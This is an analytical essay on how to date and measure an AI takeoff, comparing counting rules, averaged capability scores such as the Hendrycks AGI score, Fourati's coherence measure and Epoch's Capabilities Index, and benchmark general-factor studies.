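People also disagree about how much help the machine may have. A comment on *The term AGI is almost useless at this point (linkpost)*, a forum discussion, asks when humans first became able to design a rocket to the Moon. The normal answer is the 1960s. A contrarian could say the Stone Age, since people then lacked only the right surroundings, or that it hasn't happened yet, because nobody alone in a room with a notepad could produce a plan that works. All three answers have equivalents in arguments about AI. Some people think that today's models already have the raw intelligence and lack only scaffolding, the surrounding software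 that would turn them into capable agents. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd replies that some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill, and that if nobody has built the scaffolding then nobody has built the AGI. His second point seems right for dating, because a date should record what a machine could do with the tools that existed at the time.

### Five skills and their dates

Agreeing on the cost, the person and the tools would give each skill exact dates, but the takeoff as a whole would still have no single length. Here are five invented skills, with years counted from the day the first one reaches human level.

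| Skill | Human date | Superhuman date | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| D | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| E | 22 | 26 | 4 |

The takeoff lasts 26 years if we measure from the date the first skill reaches human level to the date the last skill becomes superhuman. If AI reaches each level only when all five skills do, the takeoff lasts 4 years, from year 22 to year 26. If AI reaches each level when the median skill does, the third of the five, the takeoff lasts 3 years. If each level requires four of the five skills, it lasts 6 years. Bostrom would class the 26-year takeoff as slow and the others as moderate, although the events are the same in all four cases.

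Year 22 illustrates Grace's and Baumann's point. When skill E reaches human level, A has been superhuman for 18 years, B for 13, C for 9 and D for 2. The four-year takeoff measured by "all" is only the time E takes to cross.

Each of these choices is a counting rule, which sets how many skills must reach a level before AI counts as having reached it. The start and end of the takeoff can use different rules. If the takeoff starts when all five skills are at human level and ends when four of the five are superhuman, it starts in year 22 and ends in year 20, so its length is minus 2 years. With the same start, if three superhuman skills are enough to end it, its length is minus 9 years. This table gives the length in years for every combination of rules.

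| Skills at human level to start | 1 superhuman to end | 2 to end | 3 to end | 4 to end | 5 to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 20 | 26 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 17 | 23 |
| 3 | −6 | −1 | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| 4 | −10 | −5 | −1 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | −18 | −13 | −9 | −2 | 4 |

Nine of the 25 answers are negative, and none of them is on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the two rules match.

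### Why matching rules never give a negative length

That is true of any set of skills. Write $H_k$ for the date when $k$ skills have reached human level, and $S_k$ for the date when $k$ skills are superhuman. On the date $S_k$ there are $k$ superhuman skills, and each of them must already have reached human level. So at least $k$ skills had reached human level by then, and therefore

$$H_k \le S_k.$$

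The proof requires the same list of skills at both ends of the takeoff, skills that don't fall back below a threshold after reaching it, and a superhuman standard at least as high as the human one. It still holds if some skills count more than others, as long as the weights are the same at both ends.

A little more work shows how long the interval can be. Take the $k$ skills that are superhuman on the date $S_k$, and pick the one that reached human level last. It can't have done so before $H_k$, so its whole journey from human to superhuman fits inside the interval. In the other direction, if no skill takes more than $M$ years to make that journey, then the $k$ skills that were at human level on the date $H_k$ are all superhuman $M$ years later. Together these give

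$$\text{shortest single-skill time} \;\le\; S_k - H_k \;\le\; \text{longest single-skill time}.$$

In the example, the single-skill times run from 3 years to 6, and so do all the lengths on the diagonal.

Matching rules give this reliability but leave out the gaps between the skills. If the five skills were a century apart and each still took the same time to cross the human range, the diagonal would still read 4, 6, 3, 6 and 4 years. A "four-year takeoff" under matching rules therefore measures how fast skills cross the human range. It doesn't show whether the whole change took a generation or half a millennium, which could matter more to a government deciding how long it has to adapt.

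The length of a takeoff can be negative only if the end line requires fewer skills than the start line. It is then negative whenever enough skills become superhuman to meet the end line before the last skill needed for the start line reaches human level.

Few people would deliberately require "all" skills at the start of a takeoff and only "three of five" at the end. The mismatch arises when people take the two milestones from different sources. The expert surveys' milestone covers every task, while the AI Futures Project's covers virtually all cognitive tasks. A writer who uses the first as the start and the second as the end has moved from "all" to "virtually all" and has also dropped manual work. If skill E is household repair, that writer's takeoff ends 2 years before it starts.

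### Undefined, ambiguous and negative lengths

If a forecaster says that takeoff will be short but has no counting rule in mind, her claim is undefined, because no possible set of dates could show it to be true or false. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that AGI claims in general have this problem, and that they mean nothing definite until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, a distribution of how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as time and computing power.

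One of his measures is a counting rule in mathematical form:

$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu,\delta}(A;B) = \sup\{\theta : \Pr_{\tau\sim\mu}(\Pi(\tau,A;B)\ge\theta)\ge 1-\delta\}$$

Here $\Pi(\tau,A;B)$ is how well the AI $A$ does on task $\tau$ with budget $B$, and $\mu$ is the distribution of tasks. The formula gives the highest performance level, $\theta$, that the AI reaches on at least a share $1-\delta$ of the tasks. If each skill supplies a fifth of the tasks, "four of five" corresponds to $\delta = 0.2$. As $\delta$ shrinks towards zero, the rule approaches "all".

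Even with a stated rule, a small change in the weights can move the date by years. Majumdar proves that a tiny change in the distribution can be enough to stop an AI from counting as an AGI. In the five-skill example, with equal weights and a threshold of 80 percent, AI reaches human level in year 14, when it has passed human level in skills A to D, which together supply exactly 80 percent of the tasks. If E instead supplies 21 percent and the other four supply 19.75 percent each, the AI covers only 79 percent in year 14 and doesn't reach the threshold until E passes human level in year 22. Raising E's weight by one percentage point therefore delays the start of the takeoff by eight years.

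Majumdar also thinks that "human-level" can't serve as a definition. He argues that people vary too much to form a clear comparison class, and that they aren't general problem solvers either, since they fail at large sums that any computer can do. He calls the phrase a sociological comparison. This goes too far, because a writer can name a particular adult and a particular list of tasks, which makes the comparison as definite as any other. But the objection still has some force, because nobody has an agreed list.

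The length of a takeoff can also be ambiguous, because people who do define human level define it differently. Toner's *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* collects definitions of AGI that sound alike. Google DeepMind's requires AI to be at least as capable as people at *most* cognitive tasks, while Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has said it should have *all* the cognitive capabilities that humans have. If the five invented skills were the cognitive ones, AI would meet Google DeepMind's definition in year 10 and Hassabis's in year 22.

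Toner thinks these differences would have mattered little if AI had improved smoothly, say from the level of a preschooler to that of a high schooler and then a PhD graduate, because it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. With uneven progress, it meets them at different times. Serious people claimed that AGI had arrived in April 2025, in December 2025 and in February 2026, while others said it was at least a decade away.

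Because of this ambiguity, people who expect the same future can disagree about takeoff speed. Suppose two forecasters agree on every date in the table, and both say the takeoff ends when all five skills are superhuman. The first uses "AGI" for human level in two of the five skills, and says that AGI comes in year 3 and takeoff takes 23 years. The second uses it for human level in all five, and says that AGI comes in year 22 and takeoff takes 4 years. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* suggests that this happens in practice, because people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a milder version of it, which exaggerates how long they believe the takeoff will be.

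Planned Obsolescence points out that the disagreement is only partly about definitions. Many people who aren't worried about AI apparently expect that automating scientific research would speed up technology only modestly, while others expect centuries of progress within months. Agreeing on what counts as human level would not settle that dispute.

AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* asks: if AGI is such a momentous milestone, shouldn't it be obvious when somebody has built it? The question is a good argument against expecting everything to change on a particular day, but a weaker argument that nothing momentous is happening. The Industrial Revolution changed most of what people do all day, and historians still can't date its start to within a decade.

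A negative length, unlike the other two, is not vague. The speaker has chosen definite rules for the start and the end, and the subtraction is correct. The answer is useless as a duration because the end rule was easier to meet than the start rule. It does show that some skills were far beyond human level before others had reached it. In that limited sense, the minus six years for chess and photographs is a correct measurement of how uneven AI progress has been.

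### Can "all human skills" settle it?

Defenders of the classic definition can say that it always specified when takeoff starts and ends. Takeoff begins with the first artificial process that can do everything people can do, and it ends with the first that is overwhelmingly better at everything they do. Because both dates depend on all skills, the length of takeoff is well defined and can't be negative. In the example, takeoff lasts 4 years by this definition.

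A definition of takeoff has to use the same list of skills for its start and its end. It is easy to write "all human feats" for the start and "all cognitive feats" for the end, which drops manual work from the second list. The definition also has to leave out skills with a low ceiling, or require only a tie in them. Any adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can ever be overwhelmingly better at it, and draughts has nearly the same limit. A takeoff that requires superiority at every skill will therefore never end.

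A single process that can do everything can't arrive before every skill has reached human level in at least one machine. It could arrive some time after that if the skills are spread across machines that are hard to combine.

The other problems can be fixed, but the date can't, because the definition starts the takeoff in year 22, when four of the five skills are already superhuman. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* discusses one such milestone, when machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and says it will come after the things people should pay attention to. A defender could accept this and say that the definition only names an interval, whether or not the interval is important. That seems fair to me as a defense of the wording, but Bostrom wanted the length of the takeoff to indicate how much time people would have to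 respond, and an interval that starts in year 22 can't do that for anything that happened in year 15.

One commenter on *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* offers a more modest defense, that the term is useful in hypothetical discussions for a system that is neither obviously below nor obviously above people across a broad range of abilities, even if no such system ever exists. Physicists reason about frictionless surfaces in the same way. But measuring a takeoff interval requires an actual start date, and a system that never exists doesn't have one.

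### Vague only from close up

Toner doesn't think vagueness is always a fault. She compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud, a spread of many related points that looks small from far away. When people coined the term in the early 2000s, each AI system could do only one thing, such as recognize zip codes, and "AGI" pointed in a clear enough direction. The best systems are now inside the cloud, since they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others. In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving similarly compared the term to "the Bay Area", which is vague only when one is close.

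The comparison is a good defense of old forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Someone forecasting it 200 years ahead can ignore a 22-year gap between the first skill to reach human level and the last, because the forecast is bound to be off by more than that anyway. The same defense doesn't work for forecasts of takeoff speed. A person in New York can say roughly how far away the Bay Area is without naming a town, but the time it takes to drive across the Bay Area depends on where the driver enters and leaves, even when the person estimating it is in New York. Similarly, the length of a takeoff depends on which skills mark its start and end, so it was as vague in 2014 as it is now, though people were less likely to notice then.

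Superintelligence, the end point of a takeoff, has the same problem. Toner thinks it is still distant enough to be a useful direction to point in, though she grants that it is fuzzy too. The linkpost disagrees, arguing that superintelligence isn't far away in domains where a computer can check the answers, because developers can improve results there by letting a model do more computation on each problem. If so, AI will become superhuman at some skills long before others. In the five-skill example, the superhuman dates are spread over 22 years, the same spread as the human-level dates.

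### When the spread is small enough to ignore

The longest estimate of a takeoff runs from the date the first skill reaches human level to the date the last skill becomes superhuman. The shortest runs from the last human-level date to the first superhuman date. The difference between these estimates is the spread of the human-level dates plus the spread of the superhuman dates. In the example, the estimates range from minus 18 to 26 years, a difference of 22 plus 22, or 44 years. If this difference is small compared with the takeoff itself, it doesn't matter much which rule a forecaster uses to choose the dates.

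The effect of a given spread in human-level dates depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Suppose that every skill takes ten years to go from human to superhuman and that all the human-level dates fall within a single year. Every combination of rules then gives a takeoff of between 9 and 11 years, so the choice of rule matters little. If instead every skill takes one month, with the same one-year spread, the results range from minus 11 months to 13 months. People who expect a fast takeoff therefore most need the skills to reach human level together, because the interval they claim to measure is short.

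AI has already passed human level at some skills, such as arithmetic and chess, so no single date can apply to every skill. A fast takeoff might still bring the remaining skills to human level together, since an AI that is very good at research could quickly fix its own weaknesses.

Only the rules that people actually use have to agree, and nobody seriously proposes to date the takeoff from when AI passed humans at arithmetic. If everyone in an argument requires at least nine-tenths of human skills at the start, the dates of the early skills don't matter. The only spread that matters is the time between AI reaching nine-tenths of the skills and reaching all of them. That could be a few months, or decades if the last tenth includes something like plumbing.

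The evidence up to late 2026 doesn't yet support using a single date for human-level AI. AI has already met a threshold for the start of takeoff that requires only two-hour software tasks at 50 percent success, but not one that also requires manual work. The gap between those two dates is already more than a year, which is too long to ignore for anyone who expects a takeoff of a few months.

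## Can all the skills be combined into one score?

A counting rule records only whether each skill has reached a set level, so an AI whose last skill is at 99 percent of the human standard gets the same result as an AI that can't do that skill at all. An average uses the skill levels themselves. It also puts the start and end lines of the takeoff on one scale. A rising score has to pass the lower start line first, so the takeoff can't have a negative length.

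### Ten domains with ten points each

The most developed attempt at a single score is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. The skills it scores come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on a century of statistics on test results. Each of ten broad domains counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI.

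| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts that most educated people have met | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
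| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Finding known facts quickly, without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks fast | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The definition lists tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available at the time. Two graders may disagree by a few points.

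Any date taken from the total depends partly on which skills are counted and how high the human standard is. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out physical skills because they want to measure the mind, so a robot loses no points for being unable to open a jar. A score of 100 describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, including calculus and the facts about Iran's Guardian Council, so most graduates would presumably score lower.

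Workarounds don't count toward the score either. Developers compensate for missing long-term memory by giving a model very long texts, such as a whole codebase, each time they use it, and they attach a search engine to compensate for invented facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these tricks "capability contortions" and think they give a brittle illusion of generality. They are probably right that a long text is a poor substitute for memory on work that takes weeks. But an employer doesn't care where the memory is kept if the job gets done, and a score that ignores tools will give a later date for human level than one that allows them.

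The choice that matters most for takeoff is capping each domain at ten points, however good the AI gets. Both models read hundreds of times faster than a person, but each gets only one point for this in the speed domain, the same as a person who reads at a normal rate. Both score zero on reaction times. Their total speed score is three out of ten, which describes neither their reading nor their reactions very well.

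Scores for newer models are hard to find. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed GPT-4 and GPT-5. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that business-as-usual research and engineering will mostly be enough to close the remaining gap. Khoja, who helped write the definition, puts the chance of a score of at least 95 at 50 percent by the end of 2028 and 80 percent by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident.

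### Making weak domains count for more

In a plain average, ten extra points in mathematics make up for ten missing points in memory. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. They warn that an AI could score 90 percent with no long-term memory storage and be disabled by a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each skill alongside the total.

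Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the average instead. The generalized mean is a family of averages with one adjustable number, $p$. To compute it, raise every score to the power $p$, take the plain average of the results, and undo the power at the end:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{x_1^p + x_2^p + \dots + x_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $n$ is the number of domains and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the scores in them, with any score of zero replaced by a tiny positive number. At $p = 1$ the formula is the plain average. At $p = 0$ it is undefined, but its limit is the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the scores. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean. As $p$ goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, which is the weakest-skill rule.

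An AI with one skill at 100 percent of human level and another at 25 percent has a plain average of 62.5, a geometric mean of 50, a harmonic mean of 40 and a minimum of 25. The lower the exponent $p$, the less the strong skill compensates for the weak one.

Fourati's summary number is the area under the curve of $\text{AGI}_p$ as $p$ runs from −1 to 1, divided by the width of that range, so it is an average of averages. Applied to the domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, the family gives these percentages:

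| Model | Plain mean ($p=1$) | $p=0.5$ | Geometric mean ($p=0$) | $p=-0.5$ | Harmonic mean ($p=-1$) | Area measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 is about 24 percent of the way to AGI on the area measure, compared with 58 percent on the plain average. (Fourati's 58 is a point above the published total, but the difference doesn't matter much.) Fourati considers even 24 percent optimistic because the ten domain scores are themselves plain averages of smaller tests.

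### The floor does most of the work

GPT-5 scores zero in one domain, long-term memory storage. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so the 16 percent in the table is above zero only because Fourati sets a floor of 0.000001. The size of that floor substantially affects the score.

GPT-5's nine nonzero published domain scores, written as fractions between 0 and 1, multiply to 0.00726. Replacing the tenth domain's zero with a floor of 0.000001 and taking the tenth root of the product gives 0.153, or about 15 percent. With the same scores, a floor of 0.01 gives 0.386, or about 39 percent. The same calculation for both models with four different floors gives these results.

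| Floor | GPT-4, geometric mean | GPT-5, geometric mean | GPT-5 divided by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.2% | 15% | 66 |
| 0.001 | 4% | 31% | 8 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 39% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 49% | 2 |

The last column is worrying for anyone who wants to time a takeoff, because the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is either a doubling or a 66-fold increase, depending on the floor. GPT-4 has zeros in four domains and GPT-5 in one, so a lower floor reduces GPT-4's score far more.

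The combined score also depends on the scale used for the individual skills. Fourati's formula, as printed, takes scores from 0 to 100. With a floor of 0.000001 on that scale, GPT-5 would score about 10 percent. The published 16 percent must therefore come from scores between 0 and 1, which is the scale Fourati's appendix uses when applying the floor.

Fourati suggests interpreting the floor as the smallest competence that a test could detect. That is sensible, but it would require a much higher floor. Hendrycks and colleagues score each domain in whole points out of ten, so the smallest score above zero is 10 percent. A floor of 0.1 would then be about right, and GPT-5's geometric mean would be 49 percent, not very far below its plain average.

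The area measure is steadier, but it still depends on the floor and on the range of $p$. GPT-5's published scores give about 23 percent with a floor of 0.000001 and about 36 percent with a floor of 0.01. When $p$ is negative, a single zero pulls the average close to zero, so half of Fourati's range adds very little to GPT-5's score. With a range from 0 to 1 and the original floor, the score would be about 45 percent.

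Fourati compares the combined scores with results from outside benchmarks. GPT-5 scored between about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6 percent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. These results are closer to the area measure than to the plain average. I think this is weak evidence for the area measure, because the percentage of puzzles solved is not a percentage of human ability, and a hard enough test would give a score close to any low number.

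Fourati also simulates a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in long-term memory storage, which rises from 0 to 30 percent. The plain average rises by three points, while the geometric mean, by the same arithmetic as before, rises from 15 to 54 percent. A little memory may well make an AI much more useful, in which case the jump is realistic, but most of it occurs between 0 and 1 percent, where its size depends on the floor. A takeoff timed on this score would seem to speed up enormously as soon as an AI had even poor long-term memory.

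The plain average is still flawed because, as Fourati argues, it lets a strong domain hide a missing one. Fourati's advice to publish the whole curve avoids having to choose one value of $p$. With a floor of around 0.1, the curve would be a reasonable way to show how uneven a model is, though it would be less dramatic than the published one.

### What a perfect capped score measures

When scores have a cap, the choice of average stops mattering at the top. If no domain can exceed 100 percent, an average of 100 percent requires every domain to be at 100, because a domain that falls short has nothing above 100 to balance it. This holds for the plain mean, for the geometric and harmonic means, and for any set of weights as long as no weight is zero. So the date when AI first scores 100 on the Hendrycks scale is the date when its weakest domain reaches the human standard, and ten domains and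 ten weights have produced the same answer as the weakest-skill rule. (Some definitions of AGI demand every faculty outright and skip the averaging.)

A lower pass mark gives a different date. With ten equally weighted domains, an AI that scores zero in one loses ten points, so a pass mark of 90 would admit the amnesiac AI that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about. Khoja's mark of 95 would admit an AI with one domain at 50 percent and the rest at 100. That seems a reasonable start line to me because it tolerates one mediocre skill but no missing ones. Choosing it still requires a judgment, separate from the score, about which weaknesses are acceptable.

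The cap also prevents the score from marking the end of a takeoff. An AI that has just matched a well-educated adult in all ten domains scores 100, as does one that outthinks all of humanity in all ten, so the score can't track a takeoff that starts at 100.

Hendrycks and colleagues didn't design their score for timing takeoffs, and they define superintelligence separately, as AI that greatly exceeds people in *virtually all* domains of interest. Using that definition to mark the end of takeoff brings back the mismatch between "all" and "virtually all". Suppose nine domains out of ten count as virtually all. An AI that is vastly superhuman in nine domains and at 90 percent in the tenth would then be a superintelligence with an AGI score of 99, so it would reach the end of takeoff without reaching the score of 100 that marks the start.

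### Scores above 100 percent

Removing the cap gives the scale room for an end line, but it can put the start too early, because one very strong skill can raise the whole average. If one of ten skills is at 1,000 percent of human level and the other nine are at zero, the plain average is 100 percent. An electronic computer of the 1940s did thousands of additions a second. If a clerk did one every two seconds, the computer was at about 200,000 percent of human level or more at addition. Averaged with nine skills at zero, that is at least 20,000 percent, or 200 times human level, for a machine with no other abilities.

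Lower values of $p$ limit how far one skill can carry the rest. The invented example of calculation and household repair shows by how much. Calculation reached human level in year 0 and was far beyond the best people by year 5, and repair did the same in years 20 and 22. Suppose that "far beyond" means ten times human level and that each skill grows by a constant factor every year. Then in year $t$ calculation is at $10^{t/5}$ times human level and repair is at $10^{(t-20)/2}$. Each average reaches 1 and 10 at these dates:

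| Average of the two skills | Reaches human level | Reaches ten times human level | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Year 1.5 | Year 6.5 | 5.0 years |
| Geometric mean | Year 14.3 | Year 17.1 | 2.9 years |
| Harmonic mean | Year 19.4 | Year 21.4 | 2.0 years |
| Minimum | Year 20 | Year 22 | 2.0 years |

All four lengths are positive, as they must be. But on the plain mean, the takeoff ends in year 6.5, when the AI's repair skill is less than a millionth of a person's. On the geometric mean, it starts when calculation is at 720 times human level and repair is at 1/720 of human level, and it ends when repair is at 4 percent. Only the harmonic mean puts the takeoff close to the day when the AI can do both jobs.

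An advantage of the harmonic mean is that one very strong skill can raise it only so far. If nine skills out of ten are at half of human level, the harmonic mean can't pass 56 percent however good the tenth becomes, whereas the plain mean would reach 100 percent with the tenth at 550 percent. A weak skill still lowers the harmonic mean less than it lowers the minimum. If nine skills were enormously superhuman, the harmonic mean would be about 100 percent with the last skill at only 10 percent of human level.

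So an uncapped average with a negative $p$ might be the best combined score for timing a takeoff, if anyone could compute one. This is difficult because test scores stop at 100 percent, and for most skills there is no agreed meaning for "ten times as good as a person". A machine can do ten times as many additions per second as a person, but it isn't obvious what ten times the reading comprehension would mean.

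Even chess, which has excellent ratings, can't be included in an average of percentages, because its ratings have no true zero. The best program in 2020 had a rating only 23 percent higher than Magnus Carlsen's peak, though it would have taken nearly all the points against him. Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 10,000 to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged but shrink the program's lead to about 5 percent.

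### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids the cap differently, by relying on harder tests once easier ones reach their limit. Its Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach behind the index. The statistical method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams.

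The index assigns every model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and every benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the benchmark's slope controls how fast the score rises with capability. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model's index must rise about 35 points to lift its expected score from 20 percent to 80 on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

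A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the recorded scores, with a range of plausible values for each. Two benchmarks can be compared through models tested on both. If a model does well on an old test and badly on a new one, the new one must be harder. A later model tested only on the new test can then go on the same scale as an earlier model tested only on the old one. Epoch AI counts a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near the top or bottom give little information about a model's capability.

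A combined index is a good measure of pace. Epoch AI's record of the leading models rises from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests using such a series to detect a sudden acceleration, which some people expect once AI automates AI research. Detecting one doesn't require knowing where human level falls on the index.

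The index alone can't be used to measure how long a takeoff lasts, because that requires a start and an end threshold, and the index has neither. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other value follows from those. If it had chosen 0 and 1,000 instead, every expected benchmark score would be the same. Epoch AI says that an index value "on its own, is an abstract number", and publishes a chart that converts values back into benchmark scores.

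The index value that matches human performance depends on which benchmark is used to work it out. Suppose, for illustration, that people average 80 percent on both ARC-AGI and WeirdML. A model should reach 80 percent on ARC-AGI at an index of 152.0 and on WeirdML at 162.7. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then the leading model, passed the lower value in November 2025 with a score of 153. Seven months later, Claude Fable 5 was still just short of the higher one, but its plausible values run from about 159 to 165, so it may have been above 162.7 or well below it.

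These two benchmarks are equally difficult for AI and, by assumption, equally difficult for people, yet their estimates of human level differ by more than half a year. Estimates from real tests would differ by more. The logistic curve never reaches 100 percent, so a test that people find trivial would put human level at an extremely high index, while a graduate chemistry exam might put the average adult below every model on the chart. The index works for AI models because a model that beats another on hard tests usually beats it on easy ones too. That pattern doesn't hold between people and models, because many tasks that are easy for people are hard for models, and vice versa.

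### Do AI benchmark scores come down to one factor?

A single index makes little sense unless the benchmarks have something in common, and they have a lot. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. The figure is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so a model's rank on a coding test is a decent guide to its rank on a mathematics test.

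Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people more than a century ago. Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, and Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, $g$, to account for this. Researchers usually look for such a factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. In people, this sum typically captures 40 to 60 percent of the variation.

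For AI models the share is often larger. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 language models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. For the 19 models with complete results on five of the benchmarks, the main component accounted for 90 percent of the variation. An earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found 66 percent across 591 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a share of about half in a wider and more recent set of benchmarks.

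Part of this agreement arises because models released years apart differ on almost any task, so mixing old and new models makes all the benchmarks seem to move together. Epoch AI warns that sparse data over long periods raises the correlations. To measure this effect, Krakauer estimated each benchmark's average rise over time and kept only the amount by which each model beat or missed that trend. The main component then captured 77 percent of the variation. That is a real drop, but a model that is good for its date on one test is still usually good for its date on the others.

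Krakauer's title refers to a different finding. When he analyzed each period separately on four benchmarks, the main component's share of the variation was 92 percent for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent for those from the next six months, and 64 percent after that, when models trained to reason at length arrived. He interprets this as AI spreading out into more kinds of ability. But the last group contains only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways, so the main component would capture at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer himself says that samples this small can't settle the matter. When he adds models one by one instead of splitting them by period, the share for the same four benchmarks ends at 93 percent, barely below its peak.

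He also removed the main component and looked at what was left. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks then had negative correlations, and the average correlation was −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialization under the general factor. But if five tests count about equally towards a common component, subtracting it leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero, and five such remainders with similar spreads have an average correlation of −0.25 whatever the models are like. The pattern among the pairs is more interesting, though with 19 models it is suggestive at most. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and writing short programs, while school arithmetic and graduate-level science were negatively correlated.

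The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with the three that Burnell and colleagues found in a 2023 analysis (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling). It attributes the difference partly to test collections that don't cover all the relevant abilities. That is probably right, because a component analysis can only find differences that the chosen tests bring out.

Epoch AI's analysis found a weak second component. Strong results on tasks where a model operates a computer or works through many steps raised a model's score on this component, and strong results in vision and advanced mathematics lowered it. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had filled in missing benchmark scores by copying from similar models, which may have made the data look tidier than it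 was.

The analyst considers two explanations for the general factor. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability governs performance on everything, so raising it improves the model across the board. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark tables would look much the same under either explanation. Claude's odd profile is slight evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and didn't get exceptional mathematics along with it. Developers' spending on specialized training data for particular industries may be better evidence, though they might buy that data even if skills carried over well.

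Whichever explanation is right, a general factor describes how AI models compare with one another, not how they compare with people. Suppose each model in a series improves on the last by the same amount in two skills. The skills are then perfectly correlated, and one number captures all the variation. But if the human standard is higher in one skill by an amount that takes AI 20 years to gain, AI will reach human level in that skill 20 years later than in the other. Krakauer's 90 percent is therefore a good reason to rank language models with a single index, but it gives no reason to expect their skills to pass human level together.

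## Should the clock wait for the weakest skill?

An average lets a strong skill make up for a weak one, at least a little. The weakest-skill rule doesn't allow this. AI reaches human level on the day its last skill does, and the takeoff ends on the day its last skill is far beyond the best people. If skill $i$ has the human date $h_i$ and the superhuman date $s_i$, the takeoff runs

$$\text{from } \max_i h_i \text{ to } \max_i s_i.$$

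Both lines use the same rule, so the takeoff's length can't be negative. The rule doesn't involve weighting the skills, but someone still has to choose which skills to include and the human standard for each, and the existing proposals differ a lot on both.

### Ten faculties and a sample of people

The most detailed list comes from Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides human thinking into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system significantly weak in even one faculty would probably fail at some real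 tasks that most people can do.

Their method is to give the same tasks to AI systems and to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. The tasks should be private, so that no model has seen the answers, and an independent party should check the results. The sample should be representative of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. The researchers then work out what percentage of the sample the AI outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

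Burnell and colleagues describe three hypothetical systems. The first is below the human median in at least one faculty, the second is above the median in all ten, and the third is at the 99th percentile in all ten. Their drawing also shows the third system above the best person in the sample in every faculty. They note in a footnote that this is a somewhat stronger test and that it is hard to say how uncertain a maximum is.

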